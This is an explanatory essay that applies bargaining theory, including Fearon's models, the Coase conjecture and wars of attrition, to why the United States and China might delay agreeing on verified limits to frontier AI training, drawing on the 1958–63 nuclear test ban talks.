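# Private information about resolve in negotiations over frontier AI limits and their verification

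## What governments might limit, and what resolve means in such talks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop most of them. Many researchers and some heads of these companies think later systems could do grave harm: criminals might use them to build biological weapons, a state that pulled far ahead might threaten its rivals, and systems more capable than people might escape human control. A government that restrains its own companies to reduce these dangers gives foreign companies time to catch up. Several groups have therefore proposed that the United States and China both restrain their companies, under an agreement that lets each side check the other's compliance. So far, the two governments have not agreed to any such limit.

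Two governments might both prefer some limit on frontier AI to an unrestricted race and still fail to agree on one. One possible reason, from bargaining theory, is that neither knows how much the other would put up with if there were no deal, and each gains by seeming ready to put up with a lot. Political scientists call this readiness resolve. A government may reject a limit for reasons that have little to do with resolve, so the word is easy to use loosely.

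### The limits on offer

A developer produces a new model in a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Many proposed limits apply to this number because outsiders can count the chips, which are expensive and made by few firms.

The mildest limit would be advance notice, with each government telling the other before its companies begin a training run above a certain size. Both would give up some secrecy, but neither would have to slow its progress. A cap on training compute would forbid runs above a certain size. A verified pause would stop frontier systems from becoming more capable for some period, while inspectors from each side confirm that the other has stopped.

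In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, as a threat of human extinction. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, so developers would have to disclose them before starting. This is the draft's nearest equivalent to advance notice, though it is much stricter. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

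The cap is below the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Neither country could train such a model again, though people could keep using existing ones. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation every year. It forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia chips, worth about $500,000 together in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

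Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July 2026, comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040*, the group's post announcing the plan, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. The group puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the timetable, as the economist Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the two countries strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 once systems match top human experts, and restart in 2040. Between the deal and the pause, they raise a common ceiling on capability at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that each country lets the other's auditors into the data centres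 that hold its chips.

The two proposals would require different sacrifices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States and would give inspectors access to its chips, in return for a seat with the United States on the agreement's governing council. Other countries would also have to join, encouraged by access to AI infrastructure or pressured by sanctions.

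Plan A lets more companies and countries reach the frontier and requires developers to publish how they train their models. According to Astral Codex Ten, this gives Beijing a reason to sign, because China is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to algorithms and time to catch up are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

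### The no-deal outcome and the bargaining range

Each government weighs such terms against the no-deal outcome it expects if talks produce nothing, which here is continued, unrestricted AI development by both countries. Neither has to treat pausing alone as the alternative to a deal, because it can continue development. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a lone American pause. Gan assumes that a follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and so slows as the gap closes, and estimates that a six-month lag would take twelve months to close.

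The outcome without a deal can change, though. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wants the United States to regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. The United States would then enter talks already bound by its own rules, which would change what it faces if the talks fail.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows why there should usually be some deal that both sides prefer to war. In a simple example, two players can divide $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Those splits make up the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to no deal.

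In general, if A would win a fight with probability *p*, and fighting would cause A and B losses worth the fractions *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the prize, then both sides will prefer a deal only if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two losses, so the sides have more room for a deal when they would lose more without one.

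To take an invented example for AI, let 100 points stand for everything the two governments dispute. Suppose each gives itself an even chance of winning an unrestricted race and counts the expected harm as a loss of 20 points. Racing is then worth 30 points to each, so both would do better under any agreement that gives each more than 30. A share of the points represents a bundle of terms. Friedman's list of these terms includes who keeps the lead, who gets access to frontier research, who sets the thresholds, and who inspects sites with military links. Most of these come in degrees, and Scher and colleagues expect that negotiators might move their thresholds, so compromise terms should exist. In Fearon's model, a refusal ends the bargaining and starts a war, but an AI race goes on while diplomats talk, so a refusal may bring only delay.

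### What counts as resolve

Resolve is how much cost and risk a government will bear in the no-deal outcome rather than accept worse terms. Fearon's model captures it in the term *c*, the cost of fighting relative to the value a state places on winning. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, likewise treat the state with the lowest cost of war as the most resolved. If one government values the harm from the AI race at only 5 points, racing is worth 45 to it. It will refuse an offer of 40, and its share under any deal must now fall between 45 and 70.

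A government may put its loss at 5 because it would tolerate dangers that it fully recognises, or because it does not believe in them, and only the tolerance is resolve. We can separate the two by splitting the loss into the chance of catastrophe that the government sees in the race and the number of points it would give up to remove each percentage point of that chance. Four governments, each offered 40 points, then compare as follows.

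| Government | Its estimate of its chance of winning | Its estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Points it would give up per percentage point | Value of racing | Answer to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 10% | 2 | 50 − 20 = 30 | Accepts |
| Resolved | 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 50 − 5 = 45 | Refuses |
| Confident of winning | 65% | 10% | 2 | 65 − 20 = 45 | Refuses |
| Unworried | 50% | 2.5% | 2 | 50 − 5 = 45 | Refuses |

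The last three governments all refuse, and a rival that sees only the refusal cannot tell them apart. But they would respond differently to evidence. If the confident government learned that the race was level, its value for racing would fall to 30 and it would take the offer. It refused because its beliefs about its own and its rival's AI capability led it to expect more from racing, not because it was willing to bear more than the ordinary government. Such beliefs alone can prevent a deal. In Fearon's example, two players who are both certain of victory each value fighting at $80, so no division of $100 can satisfy both.

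The unworried government would sign if good evidence raised its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, whereas the resolved government already accepts that estimate and still refuses. So a refusal based on doubt about the danger is not resolve either, although both would appear as the same low cost in Fearon's *c*. Real governments mix these motives. If a leadership expects to win, doubts the danger and cares little about the danger it does see, new evidence on any one point may move it only part of the way toward signing.

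Resolve is also separate from the intention to comply. It determines what a government will sign, but is a poor guide to what the government will do afterwards. A government with little resolve may sign early while planning to cheat, and another may hold out for hard terms and then comply with them fully. In Gan's model, both countries gain from a mutual pause, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret.

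Resolve also does not measure a leader's ability to get a deal approved at home. A president may be content with 40 points but face a legislature that will not ratify them. This shrinks the set of deals the president can deliver without raising the president's tolerance for the race. Fearon left this out by treating each state as a single actor, though he thought domestic causes of war were very important in practice. Scher and colleagues describe an obstacle to approval when they write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. A negotiator can infer little from that about how much danger either leadership would bear.

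### Private information and the reason to misrepresent it

Private information is what one side knows about itself and the other does not. It may concern a country's resolve, the state of its AI programme or its leaders' real opinion of the risks. Ignorance of these things alone is a poor explanation for a failed deal, because if both sides lose by misjudging what the other would accept, they could simply tell each other.

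Fearon replied that each side wants good terms as well as a deal. In the AI example, a government that values racing at 30 does better if its rival believes the value is 45, because the rival would then have to offer at least 45. Every government in that position would claim 45 whatever its true value, so the rival learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proved, for a simple case, that when making a statement carries no penalty, the state that hears it makes the same demand whatever it heard, unless it picks its demands at random.

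In his example from July 1914, a true warning failed for this reason. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a bluffing Russia would have said the same thing. To be believed, a government needs to send a costly signal, an act that a government without resolve would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops.

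Governments sometimes have reason to understate their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan knew more about its own army and had better intelligence on Russia's, but it could not correct the Russian view just by saying it was strong. Fearon points out that explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A country whose developers hold an unpublished training method faces a similar choice, since the best proof of its lead may reveal the method to its rivals. Governments also have reason to hide their fear of AI. A government that privately dreads the race would concede more to end it, and would rather its rival did not know, so a leader's public confidence that the danger is small is weak evidence of what that leader believes.

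Shared uncertainty concerns facts that neither government knows and so neither can reveal. The main example is how dangerous the next generation of AI systems will be. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous systems. Shared uncertainty does not by itself prevent a deal, and it may even help, because in Fearon's model parties that dislike risk will accept a wider range of guaranteed settlements in place of a risky contest.

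The difficulty starts when the two governments no longer share the same uncertainty about the danger. One may have seen test results that the other has not, which gives it private information. Or officials in the two capitals may interpret the same results differently. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, attributes this second kind of disagreement to limits on reasoning, since fully rational parties with identical information should reach identical estimates. Exchanging data would remove the first kind of disagreement but might not remove the second.

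### Commitment problems

Even if both governments knew everything about each other's aims and limits, a deal could still fail through a commitment problem, in which both can foresee that one side will later have reason to break the agreement. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each prefers living in peace to an open duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

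In the AI example, suppose a breakout (a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit) raises the cheater's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. Cheating is then worth 75 − 20 = 55 points, so each government needs at least 55 from the agreement to keep to it. With only 100 points to share, no split can give both that much. Both would rather have 50 than race for 30, but neither can rely on the other to keep to an even split.

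These two governments need an arrangement that makes cheating less rewarding, and more candour about resolve would not provide it. The usual arrangement is verification, meaning agreed procedures for checking whether a party keeps to a limit. As 80,000 Hours describes it, Plan A adds another. If the deal collapses, each country can destroy data centres the other has built since the deal began, either with kill switches or because the data centres are in third countries. The problem may get worse over time. Chips accumulate during a pause, so in Gan's model a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. This shortens the response window, the time a party has to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. Two governments may therefore turn down a long pause even if they would both honour a short one.

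One can distinguish an information problem from a commitment problem by asking what would change a government's refusal to sign. A government that would sign once it knew the other's true limit has an information problem, while one that would still refuse for fear of what the other will do in three years has a commitment problem. Fearon treated the two mechanisms as separate but allowed that they aggravate each other, since a government unsure of its rival's motives has more reason to fear betrayal.

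### What governments may not know about their own companies

The states in Fearon's model know their own strength, but in AI, companies hold much of that knowledge. 80,000 Hours lists whistleblower protection and more AI capacity within government among the policies that the group behind Plan A wants in the meantime, and Axios reports that the group would force AI labs to be more transparent. These proposals suggest a gap in what governments know, since governments would have less need of them if they already knew what their developers could do. This evidence is indirect, and the gap may differ between Washington and Beijing.

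A company that keeps its strongest model in-house has private information that both its own government and the foreign one may lack. To the negotiators this looks like shared uncertainty, although the company knows the answer. Officials may then overstate their country's position in good faith. They may also revise it during talks, when a company reports a breakthrough and racing seems worth 45 points instead of 30. Their tolerance for losses and risk has not changed, but the other side sees a government that has hardened its terms and may well attribute this to resolve.

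## How private information about resolve can delay an agreement

A government that does not know how resolved its rival is can start with a low offer. An unresolved rival might accept it, but a resolved one would refuse, and the government could then make a better offer. This process, called screening, delays agreement whenever the rival is resolved. It is the simplest explanation of how private information about resolve could delay a limit on frontier AI, but it accounts for less delay than one might expect.

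### Screening with one offer and with several

Suppose the total value in dispute is 1. One government, the proposer, makes all the offers, and everyone knows that it would get 0.45 without a deal. The other government, the receiver, would get 0.40 without a deal if it is resolved and 0.25 if it is not. Only the receiver knows whether it is resolved. There is a bargaining range in either case, because the two governments' no-deal values add up to less than 1.

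Suppose first that the proposer can make only one offer. If it offers 0.40, the receiver accepts whether or not it is resolved, and the proposer keeps 0.60. If it offers 0.25, only an unresolved receiver accepts. The proposer keeps 0.75 if the receiver accepts and gets 0.45 if it refuses. Let *q* be the chance that the receiver is unresolved. The low offer is then worth 0.75*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*) = 0.45 + 0.30*q* on average, which is more than 0.60 when *q* is above one half. At *q* = 0.6 the low offer is worth 0.63, so the proposer gains 0.03 on average by accepting a 40 percent risk of no deal.

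Governments can usually try again, though. Suppose the proposer can make a new offer every year, and the numbers are what each side receives per year. Suppose also that both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value a benefit next year at nine tenths of the same benefit now. The first year then accounts for one tenth of an outcome's total value, and the later years for the rest.

An unresolved receiver can now refuse the first offer and be mistaken for a resolved one. It would then get 0.25 for a year and 0.40 from then on, which is worth 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.385, so it refuses any first offer below that. The proposer can still screen by offering 0.385 now and 0.40 next year. If the receiver is unresolved, the proposer keeps 0.615. If the receiver is resolved, the proposer gets 0.45 for a year and 0.60 afterwards, which is worth 0.585. At *q* = 0.6, this plan is worth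 0.603 to the proposer, only 0.003 more than offering 0.40 at once.

The gain and the delay both shrink as offers come faster (again with *q* = 0.6):

| Time until the next offer | Opening offer | Gain over offering 0.40 at once | Delay if the receiver is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further offer | 0.25 | 0.03 | No deal |
| One year | 0.385 | 0.003 | One year |
| One month | 0.3987 | 0.0003 | One month |
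| One week | 0.3997 | 0.00006 | One week |

A proposer that is more confident the receiver is unresolved starts lower and takes more steps, but not many more. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, derive the full sequence of offers for a war in which the sides bargain while they fight, and their formulas also apply to this example. With yearly offers, the proposer opens at 0.385 if *q* is between 0.50 and 0.76, and at about 0.37 if *q* is slightly higher. Even a proposer who is 99 percent sure that the receiver is unresolved reaches 0.40 within six further offers, which takes at most six months with monthly offers or six weeks with weekly ones.

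Economists call the general result the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1972 about a monopolist selling durable goods. Customers will wait if they expect the monopolist to cut its price, so it has to charge a low price from the start. In bargaining, as the time between offers approaches zero, the sides agree almost at once, on terms close to what the most resolved receiver would demand. The proposer would do better if it could bind itself never to improve its first offer, because an unresolved receiver would then take 0.25. But the receiver knows that the proposer would gain by offering more after a refusal.

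### Private information about capability

Fearon and Jin ask whether the conjecture also holds in war. In their model, a government makes offers to a rebel group while the two sides fight, and either side may win outright before they settle. The rebels know whether they are weak or strong, but the government initially knows only that there is a 75 percent chance they are weak.

If the rebels' only secret is how much the fighting harms them, the conjecture holds. A war that the first offer fails to prevent lasts about two months on average and three at most with one offer a month, and at most three days with one offer a day.

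Private information about military strength, unlike private information about costs, can cause long delays even when offers are frequent. Suppose strong rebels would win 51 percent of the wars that end in outright victory, and weak rebels 49 percent. Adding this slight difference to the difference in costs raises the average length of a war to 4.4 months and the maximum to nine months when offers are monthly. With daily offers, the longest war still lasts more than six months. In another example, the government can never defeat strong rebels and needs three years on average to defeat weak ones. Wars then last an average of 3.4 years with monthly offers and 3.0 years with weekly offers.

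A rival's costs matter only to the rival, while its capability also affects what the proposer can expect without a deal. Suppose the receiver's secret in the screening example is instead the state of its AI programme. If the programme is strong, the race is worth 0.40 to the receiver and 0.45 to the proposer, as before. If it is weak, the proposer would probably win, and the race is worth 0.25 to the receiver and 0.65 to the proposer. A proposer who puts the chance of a weak programme at 80 percent expects 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.61 from racing. Offering 0.40, which the receiver is sure to accept, would leave the proposer with 0.60, so it would rather race.

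*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström 2023) calls this the lemons condition, after George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. A buyer who thinks a car is probably a bad one (a lemon) will not pay the price that the owner of a good car would need. The paper proves that when the condition holds, some delay remains however quickly one offer follows another. A weak receiver can feign strength by refusing everything below 0.40, so offering 0.40 is worthwhile for the proposer only if the offer comes late.

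Their method of proof gives a minimum delay for the AI example. The proposer must get at least 0.61, because it can get that by racing, and a strong receiver must get at least 0.40. With 1 to share, that leaves a weak receiver at most (1 − 0.61 − 0.2 × 0.40) / 0.8 = 0.3875 on average. For a weak receiver to get no more than this by feigning strength, the wait for 0.40 must average at least ten months, even with daily offers.

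The actual wait may be much longer. Fearon and Jin report a formula by Deneckere and Liang for the longest delay when offers come in rapid succession and the parties learn only from each other's answers. In the example, that delay is nearly eight years. About a quarter of weak receivers would accept at the outset, and almost all the others would hold out until the end. The long delay depends on the proposer believing that the receiver is likely to be weak. If the proposer put the chance of a weak programme below 75 percent, racing would be worth less than 0.60 to it, and the parties would again settle quickly.

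Fearon argued in an unpublished 2013 paper that even with private information about strength, the sides would settle quickly as long as accepted offers were binding. Baliga and Sjöström showed that this was wrong, and Fearon and Jin acknowledge that the 2013 paper analysed that case incorrectly.

Governments, however, can often go back on an offer they regret. If the receiver in the example accepted 0.38, it would reveal that its programme was weak. The proposer would then rather race for 0.65 than keep 0.62. A weak receiver can foresee this, so it refuses. Fearon and Jin show that under these conditions the parties can go for long periods without making a serious offer, repeating demands that both know are unacceptable, until fighting reveals enough about their strength. Years without serious proposals on AI would be consistent with this pattern, but also with a shared belief that no limit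 could be enforced.

This kind of delay can also occur when both sides make offers, as they do in the model in Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003). In that model, one side is unsure how likely it is to win each battle. States that care enough about the future put off agreement to learn more from each other's offers and from the fighting, because settling early might mean settling on worse terms. An AI race also produces evidence, since companies release models that rivals can test. In Fearon and Jin's model, evidence from the contest shortens the longest delays but also makes an immediate settlement less likely.

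If a government refuses an AI agreement because it would tolerate more danger, its private information is about its own costs, and frequent offers should soon overcome the refusal. But a government that knows its developers are ahead has private information about the race itself, and it may hold out for years. Hidden capability is therefore the more likely explanation for a long deadlock when proposals are frequent.

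Secret evidence about the danger also matters to both governments, but it should not cause long delay. A government whose tests suggest that the next systems are fairly safe will want more in return for giving up the race. If the tests are right, racing is also safer for its rival. So if the receiver accepts low terms because it has seen alarming results, racing is likewise worse for the proposer than it had thought. The proposer then has no reason to regret the deal, and Fearon and Jin's condition for long delay, which requires that regret, is not met.

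### What counteroffers change

In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, two states take turns making offers, and either can go to war at any point, whereas Fearon's 1995 model ended with the first refusal. One state is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the status quo, and the other does not know how costly a war would be for the dissatisfied state.

Suppose, in their model, that the status quo gives the dissatisfied state 0.10 and that war is worth 0.40 to it if it is resolved. Its rival would concede as much as 0.70 to avoid a war. If the dissatisfied state receives a poor offer but expects to get 0.70 by making a counteroffer in the next round, waiting is worth 0.10(1 − δ) + 0.70δ, where δ is its discount factor. This is more than 0.40 whenever δ is above 0.5, so even a resolved state will make a counteroffer instead of fighting, unless it is very impatient.

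When the dissatisfied state is patient enough, Leventoğlu and Tarar find equilibria (sets of strategies in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy) with no risk of war. They cite the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany first demanded all of the French Congo, then settled for considerably less without a war. They also find equilibria in which a low offer leads to war even though the state is patient, but they consider these less plausible because they require a resolved state to expect none of the benefit of avoiding war from any later agreement.

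Their result suggests that private information about resolve is more likely to delay an AI agreement than to end the talks, but it gives much less indication of how long the delay would last. The delay they prove lasts one round. It arises when the satisfied state is less patient than the other and wants to enjoy the status quo a little longer, and it would arise even if neither side had private information. They argue that talks might take more rounds if each side were unsure of the other's costs, but they do not prove it.

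### Holding out over terms

Governments may also delay because each expects the other to give way first. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this situation. Two states must choose between two agreements, each favouring a different state, but both states prefer either agreement to none. They hold out until one concedes, then start to cooperate and have to enforce the agreement.

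In the enforcement stage, each state would gain for a while by cheating. Let *r* be the rate at which states discount the future and Δ the time it takes to detect and answer a violation. Let *a* be what a cheater receives per year until then, *z* what it would receive per year by complying, and *c* its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed for good. It complies if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)].

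Suppose a state's share of the deal is worth 0.4 a year, with *a* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.2. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it complies as long as the other side can detect and respond to cheating within 4.4 years. At 20 percent, the limit falls to 2.2 years, which fits theorists' long-standing argument that cooperation is easier to sustain between states that care about the future. An equal share of 0.5 would extend the limit at 10 percent to 5.3 years, so a lopsided deal is harder to enforce. The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate, which might not be true after an AI breakout that decided the race.

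If the states expect that neither agreement could be enforced, they have no reason to bargain seriously over which to choose. Fearon expects them instead to discuss how monitoring might work, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The record of past talks is therefore a biased sample. States tend to negotiate seriously where they already think they can enforce a deal, so disputes over terms will look like the main obstacle in the talks that do take place.

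The bargaining stage is a war of attrition, in which each side pays to hold out and the first to quit gives the other its preferred agreement. Let *A* be the total present value of the better agreement to a government, *B* that of the worse one, and *c* now the yearly cost of going without a deal. Suppose that the government expects its rival to concede at a rate of *h* per year. If it waits for a short time d*t*, the rival concedes with probability *h* d*t*, which brings a gain of *A* − *B*. Waiting costs *c* d*t*, and it also postpones the worse agreement that the government could have had now, a loss of *rB* d*t*. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, the government would not concede at that moment, and if it were smaller, the government would already have conceded. The standoff can continue, with some chance that either side will concede at any time, only if the two are equal:

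*h*(*A* − *B*) = *rB* + *c*, so *h* = (*rB* + *c*) / (*A* − *B*).

Suppose the better agreement is worth 0.6 a year forever and the worse one 0.4. At a discount rate of 10 percent, *A* is 6 and *B* is 4. If each government loses 0.2 a year while waiting, *h* = (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. Either government may concede first, so the average wait is 1 / (0.3 + 0.3), or about 1.7 years. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

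| Case | *A* | *B* | *c* | *h* per year | Average wait | Chance of no deal after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.7 years | 5% |
| Discount rate of 5 percent | 12 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.3 years | 22% |
| Terms of 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 4 years | 29% |
| The race itself pays 0.3 a year | 6 | 4 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 10 years | 61% |

Halving the discount rate doubles the wait for an agreement, because a government that cares more about the future gains more from decades of better terms and loses less by conceding next year instead of today. A longer shared future therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, even though it also makes one easier to enforce. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, so two governments should have less reason to hold out over a five-year limit on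 AI than over a permanent one.

In this calculation, both governments know what the agreements are worth and how much each loses by waiting. Each is unsure only of when the other will concede, so a long standoff does not prove that either is hiding its resolve. The same game also has equilibria in which one side concedes immediately, so delay is possible but not inevitable when both sides know these values.

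Fearon then makes the costs private. He sets the better agreement at 1 a year and the worse at 0, and draws each state's yearly cost at random from between 1 and 2. Each state knows its own cost but not the other's. In equilibrium, a state with cost *c* holds out for

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*c* / (2(*c* − 1))].

At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state whose cost of going without a deal is 2 concedes at once, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for four years, and one with a cost of 1.2 holds out for eleven. Holding out is a costly signal of resolve because states that suffer more without a deal concede sooner.

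The talks end when the first state concedes, on average after (1 − ln 2)/*r*, or 3.1 years at this rate. If both costs were known to be 1.5, the average wait in the same kind of standoff would be 3.3 years. So in this model, private information determines who concedes but hardly changes how long the standoff lasts. Fearon gives the expected delay as (ln 8 − 1)/*r*, or 10.8 years, but this is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have quit.

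Much of the delay in Fearon's model comes from its assumption that only two agreements are possible. Fearon admits that this is probably his most restrictive assumption, since states can usually propose something in between. In the standard models, two states that can propose compromises and have no private information typically agree at once. Fearon defends the assumption by arguing that a leader may have to win over ministries and interest groups before making any new offer, which can be very difficult. His main historical example is the arms race of the 1950s.

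### When resolve could explain years of delay

Private information about resolve can delay an agreement for years only if something prevents the proposer from improving its offers as rapidly as the Coase conjecture predicts. The most ordinary obstacle is slow decision-making within governments. If Washington or Beijing needed a year to agree internally on each new AI proposal, a proposer who was 99 percent sure that its rival was unresolved could take five years to reach terms that a resolved rival would accept. With monthly offers it would take six months at most, so slow procedure would be as responsible for the long delay as private information. Fearon and Jin doubt that the time needed to prepare offers explains the length of most wars, but AI talks involve no fighting that would push governments to prepare offers faster. Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest that mediators could help by shortening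 the time between rounds.

Concern for reputation may also delay an agreement. Fearon cites a result by the economists Abreu and Gul for bargainers who each suspect that the other may never move from its opening demand. A flexible bargainer then gains by imitating a stubborn one, and the talks become a war of attrition under almost any rules for making offers. A government might act this way over AI if it expected any concession to count against it in later talks on trade or arms, and a new leader might have particular reason to. In this case the rival does not know the government's bargaining strategy, and the government can refuse to concede even though it fears the race.

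The Coase conjecture also assumes that the proposer has no private information, but each government may be hiding how much danger it would accept. When both sides have private information, the models have many equilibria. In some, the governments settle quickly. In others, a resolved government proves its resolve by waiting. The less harm waiting does, the longer it must wait, because an unresolved government could easily imitate a short delay. Years of delay are therefore possible, but the theory does not predict them.

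Governments that lose little by waiting do not necessarily take long to agree. In the screening example, even an almost perfectly patient proposer that is 99 percent sure its rival is unresolved needs at most six further offers, and it can make them quickly. Patience matters when governments use delay as a signal or try to outlast each other. AI may be such a case, because continued development benefits both countries now, while much of the possible harm is uncertain and in the future. In the attrition example, the average wait was ten years when the race gave each side a benefit of 0.3 a year. If a serious accident turned that benefit into a loss of 0.2 a year, the average wait would fall to less than two years.

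## What past arms control talks show about the causes of delay

Private information about resolve could delay an agreement for years, but so could several other causes, and a stalled negotiation looks much the same from outside whatever the cause. Still, each cause should leave different evidence in the diplomatic record. The best place to look for it is the record of American and Soviet arms control talks, especially those on banning nuclear tests, which began in 1958 and ended in 1963 with a treaty that left out underground tests.

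### Six explanations and what each predicts

If hidden resolve causes delay, the record of past talks should show governments improving low offers after a refusal and probing for each other's bottom line, perhaps through hints they can later disown. Agreement should come soon after an event reveals how much one side will bear, on terms that both would have accepted at the start had they known each other's limits. Five rival explanations predict different patterns.

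| Cause of delay | How the talks should go | What should end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Private information about resolve | Offers improve after refusals, and each side tests the other's bottom line | A revealing event, such as a refusal or a costly signal |
| No bargaining range | Offers stay far apart, or governments negotiate mainly to impress the public | A change in what the governments want or in what they expect without a deal |
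| Hard bargaining with known aims | Each side repeats demands that the other already understands, and waits | One side tires, or a deadline arrives that neither can extend |
| Fear of cheating | The sides argue about monitoring and look for better methods | Better monitoring, or a narrower deal that is easier to check |
| Domestic opposition | Negotiators hint at terms that their own governments then reject | Leaders win over or overrule their opponents, or drop the disputed terms |
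| Shared uncertainty about the technology | Experts revise their estimates, and the governments' positions follow | Research answers the question, or the sides agree to revise the terms later |

Converging offers are weaker evidence of hidden resolve than they seem, because better monitoring instruments or a shift in domestic politics could also bring two positions together. The reasons governments give are also unreliable. Fearon notes that American military leaders who objected to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement of 1972 (SALT I) on monitoring grounds often just disliked the terms. As a check on such claims, he suggests that leaders who really think the risk of cheating is costing them a valuable agreement should be unhappy about it and looking for ways to reduce the risk.

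### The test ban talks

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They still had not agreed on one when John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian (*Summary of Print Volume VII*). Underground tests were the main difficulty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) explains that seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but they could also use the visit to spy.

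Experts outlined a system for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests at a conference in 1958. An Eisenhower administration paper, in a collection of nuclear documents published by ICAAD, argued that a complete ban under this system would lack adequate safeguards against small underground explosions. The Soviet government wanted to set the yearly number of inspections by a political decision. The US government replied that the number had to be based on scientific facts and on what instruments could detect. Draft answers written for President Eisenhower, also published by ICAAD, discuss a moratorium on tests below a certain size, whose length would depend partly on a coordinated research programme. In these drafts, Eisenhower would want inspections during the moratorium but was "not prepared to say" how many.

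Shared uncertainty and fear of cheating both fit this first stage. The Americans asked for research, and they worried about explosions that instruments might miss. Eisenhower's silence about the number could mean that he was hiding a bottom line or, equally, that his government had not chosen one.

Research could reduce the uncertainty about detection without settling how many inspections to require. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments leave 70 tremors a year unexplained and that one of them is a secret nuclear test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 4 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 10 percent chance with seven. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to 14, those chances rise to 21 and 50 percent, so three visits are more likely to find the test than seven were before. Negotiators would still have to judge whether a 21 percent chance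 of exposure is enough to deter cheating.

Daley takes this point from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who found that what counted as adequate verification depended on how much remaining risk politicians would accept, as well as on technical capability. Some politicians exploited real doubts. For example, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. In March 1963, *Towards a Test Ban*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, declared the idea disproven, though Daley describes the effect as real.

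The Geneva test ban conference went into recess in 1961, and that November the Soviet government accepted an American proposal to resume it. In July 1962 Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation, said it might become possible to do without international control stations. He thought his government could ask for less because detection instruments were improving. The Kennedy administration quickly announced that this was not its policy. Its response suggests disagreement at home, and made Dean's remark nearly useless as a guide to the least the United States would accept.

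By early 1963 the dispute seemed to have narrowed to the number of inspections allowed each year. American policy called for ten when William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that he was willing to compromise. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* records that Foster thought six would be acceptable, but does not make clear whether he told Kuznetsov so. Foster's staff were pressing for softer terms, although they had no sign that the Soviet Union would raise its figure. The United States then came down to seven, while Nikita Khrushchev offered three.

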